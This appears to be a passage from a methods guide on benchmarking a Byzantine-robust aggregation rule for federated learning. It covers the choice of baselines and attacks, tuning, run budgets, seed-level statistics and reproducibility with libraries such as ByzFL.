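The fifth and sixth candidates are included because pre-aggregation greatly improved old rules in earlier tests. The eighth shows whether the new rule still adds anything when every rule uses pre-aggregation. The original Krum can be left out because, as Bareilles and colleagues note, people often prefer Multi-Krum in practice for its better performance.

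Zhang and colleagues recommend Krum and Multi-Krum for tests with poisoned data, and FLAME for tests with malicious updates. For untargeted attacks, DnC seems a better choice than FLAME because it had higher average accuracy on both of their datasets. A test with backdoors should also include FLAME.

None of the libraries lists all of these baselines. ByzFL has mixing and adaptive clipping but not DnC, while Blades and FLPoison have DnC but neither of those steps. Adding DnC to ByzFL is probably the least work, since it needs only a few operations on a list of vectors. The researcher should then compare its output with that of Blades on the same vectors. (DnC picks coordinates at random, so both programs must use the same ones.)

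### Tuning and the test without attackers

Each rule gets up to 20 combinations of settings, including the learning rate. The researcher tries each combination without attackers, under a Gaussian noise attack, and under the Min-Max attack, and keeps the one with the best average accuracy on validation data. The final test uses other attacks, so no rule is tuned for the attacks in that test.

For the test without attackers, the researcher should still set up each rule to expect four, as a cautious operator would. If f were set to 0, the trimmed mean would trim nothing, Multi-Krum and DnC would keep every update, and mixing would average all of them. All six baselines would then return the plain mean, so the test would show no loss of accuracy for any of them.

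ByzFL's sample file doesn't set f for the trimmed mean, so the program presumably fills in the true value. Adding 0 to the list of Byzantine client counts would probably not be enough.

### Which attacks should it face?

The final test uses six attacks: sign flipping, label flipping, mimic, Opt-ALIE, Opt-IPM, and ALIE at a fixed strength. To choose that fixed strength, the researcher tries five values in one pilot run each and keeps the one that hurts the rule most. The pilot runs are useful because Opt-ALIE looks for the largest push, which may not be the most harmful one.

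The tuned attacks have to account for pre-aggregation steps such as clipping. An attacker that knew only that the aggregation rule was the trimmed mean might choose a strength that clipping makes harmless. ByzFL's code lets the user give the simulated attacker both the rule and the steps before it, so the search for an attack strength can cover the whole procedure.

In the same code, all f Byzantine clients send identical copies of one vector. A rule that only removed exact duplicates would defeat every attack that works this way, but would fail once the attackers added a little noise to each copy. Sending identical copies also rules out attacks in which clients play different roles, such as the two-client attack that Krum's designers considered.

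So the researcher also needs an attack designed specifically against the new rule, preferably by someone who didn't help invent the rule. Including this attack in the ranking would be unfair, because the baselines don't face attacks tailored to them with equal care. It is better to report the result separately, next to the best baseline's result under the same attack.

### How many runs does this take?

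A full test with 8 rules, 6 attacks, 4 corruption fractions, 3 data splits and 5 seeds needs

8 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 2,880 runs

A second task doubles this to 5,760. If each run took half an hour, one graphics card would need 120 days, before any tuning.

The choice of attack makes no difference when there are no attackers, so each rule needs 15 attacker-free runs per task instead of 90. This reduces the total from 5,760 runs to 4,560.

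A smaller plan can still cover the most important cases. It combines 16 honest clients with 0, 1, 4 or 10 Byzantine ones, so the Byzantine share of all clients is 0%, 6%, 20% or 38%. The data splits are IID and Dirichlet with α = 0.1. The tasks could be CIFAR-10 and classifying news articles by topic, which Chen and colleagues also use.

| Part of the test | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 8 rules × 20 settings × 3 conditions × 2 tasks | 960 |
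| Pilot runs for ALIE | 8 rules × 5 strengths × 2 tasks | 80 |
| No attackers | 8 rules × 2 splits × 5 seeds × 2 tasks | 160 |
| 4 attackers | 8 rules × 6 attacks × 2 splits × 5 seeds × 2 tasks | 960 |
| 1 or 10 attackers | 8 rules × 2 attacks × 2 fractions × 5 seeds × 2 tasks | 320 |
| Attack designed for the new rule | 2 rules × 2 splits × 5 seeds × 2 tasks | 40 |
| Total | | 2,520 |

The last four parts take 1,480 runs, or 31 days at half an hour per run. The tuning runs can be shorter, and rules with few settings need fewer than 20 combinations. The researcher can also try the new rule on unevenly split MNIST first and stop there if it fails.

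Most of the saving comes from the tests with 1 and 10 attackers, which use only the uneven split and the two attacks that hurt each rule most with four attackers. This could miss some failures. For example, IPM at a given strength may be harmless with four attackers but reverse the update with ten, and the plan would then leave it out of the test with ten.

Any smaller version of the test should keep the plain mean and the runs without attackers, because together they show how much accuracy a rule loses when there is no attack. Using fewer seeds would also shrink the test, but it would make all the remaining comparisons less certain.

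### How many seeds are enough?

A random seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training data and often the data split, so runs with different seeds end at different accuracies. If the accuracies of two rules vary with a standard deviation of s points over m seeds each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

s · √(2/m)

To call a gap real at the usual 5% level, it has to be larger than this error times a factor from the t-distribution, which is 2.3 for five seeds per rule. The smallest such gaps, in percentage points, are:

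| Seeds per rule | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

With three seeds, as in ByzFL's sample file, and a standard deviation of two points, a four-point lead could still be due to chance. Comparing the new rule with six baselines calls for a larger lead, because one of the six comparisons may look good by luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by six. With five seeds and a standard deviation of one point, this raises the smallest significant gap from 1.5 to about 2.2 points.

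The researcher can often detect smaller gaps by giving every rule the same seeds and comparing the results seed by seed. Here is an invented example:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | 71 | 66 | 74 | 69 | 70 | 70 |
| Best baseline | 69 | 65 | 71 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The lead of two points is probably real, because the difference between the two rules on each seed has an uncertainty of only 1.2 points. The scores vary much more than the differences do, since the second seed was hard for both rules and the third was easy for both, perhaps because of the data split. If we treated these as ten unrelated runs, the uncertainty would be 3.8 points either way, and the lead would mean little.

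This works only if a seed affects both rules in a similar way. The data split should therefore change with the seed but be the same for all rules run with that seed. The setting in ByzFL's sample file is named "training seeds", so a user should check whether it also changes the split.

Accuracy also fluctuates within a run. In an example on ByzFL's download page, three honest clients and one attacker train a model on MNIST with the trimmed mean, clipping and mixing. Accuracy was 93.2% after 300 steps, 85.9% after 400 and 95.4% after 500.

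Chen and colleagues average results over the last 10% of rounds. With ByzFL's sample settings, that would cover only two measurements, at rounds 750 and 800. Testing the model every 10 rounds would give nine.

### Where published advice conflicts

Much of this plan goes against the recommendations of Chen and colleagues, who advise making only 1% to 10% of clients malicious, drawing clients at random each round, and not letting attackers see honest updates. ByzFL lets attackers see every honest update and limits their number only by requiring that honest clients outnumber them. Zhang and colleagues tested up to 48% malicious clients and used every client in every round.

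The disagreement is partly about the purpose of a test. Chen and colleagues want to estimate the risk to systems in use, while ByzFL is meant to test whether a rule can withstand the worst attackers it is said to tolerate. New rules are usually said to withstand such attackers, so the main test should include strong attackers. It should also use all clients, so that an unlucky draw of clients doesn't decide the result.

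A researcher who also claims that the rule is ready for phones needs a second, smaller test under Chen and colleagues' conditions. It could use 100 clients, 5 of them malicious, with 10 drawn per round and attackers who see only each other's updates. Comparing the new rule, the plain mean and the best baseline under two attacks, on one data split with five seeds, would take 30 runs per task.

Other people need the complete files to repeat a test. Zhang and colleagues published the settings for each attack and defence, but the lower learning rates for slow defences are in a separate script, where a reader could easily miss them. People repeating the test also need the library's version number. An early version of ByzFL read its settings from a file with a different name and structure, so a settings file without a version number may not run a few years later.
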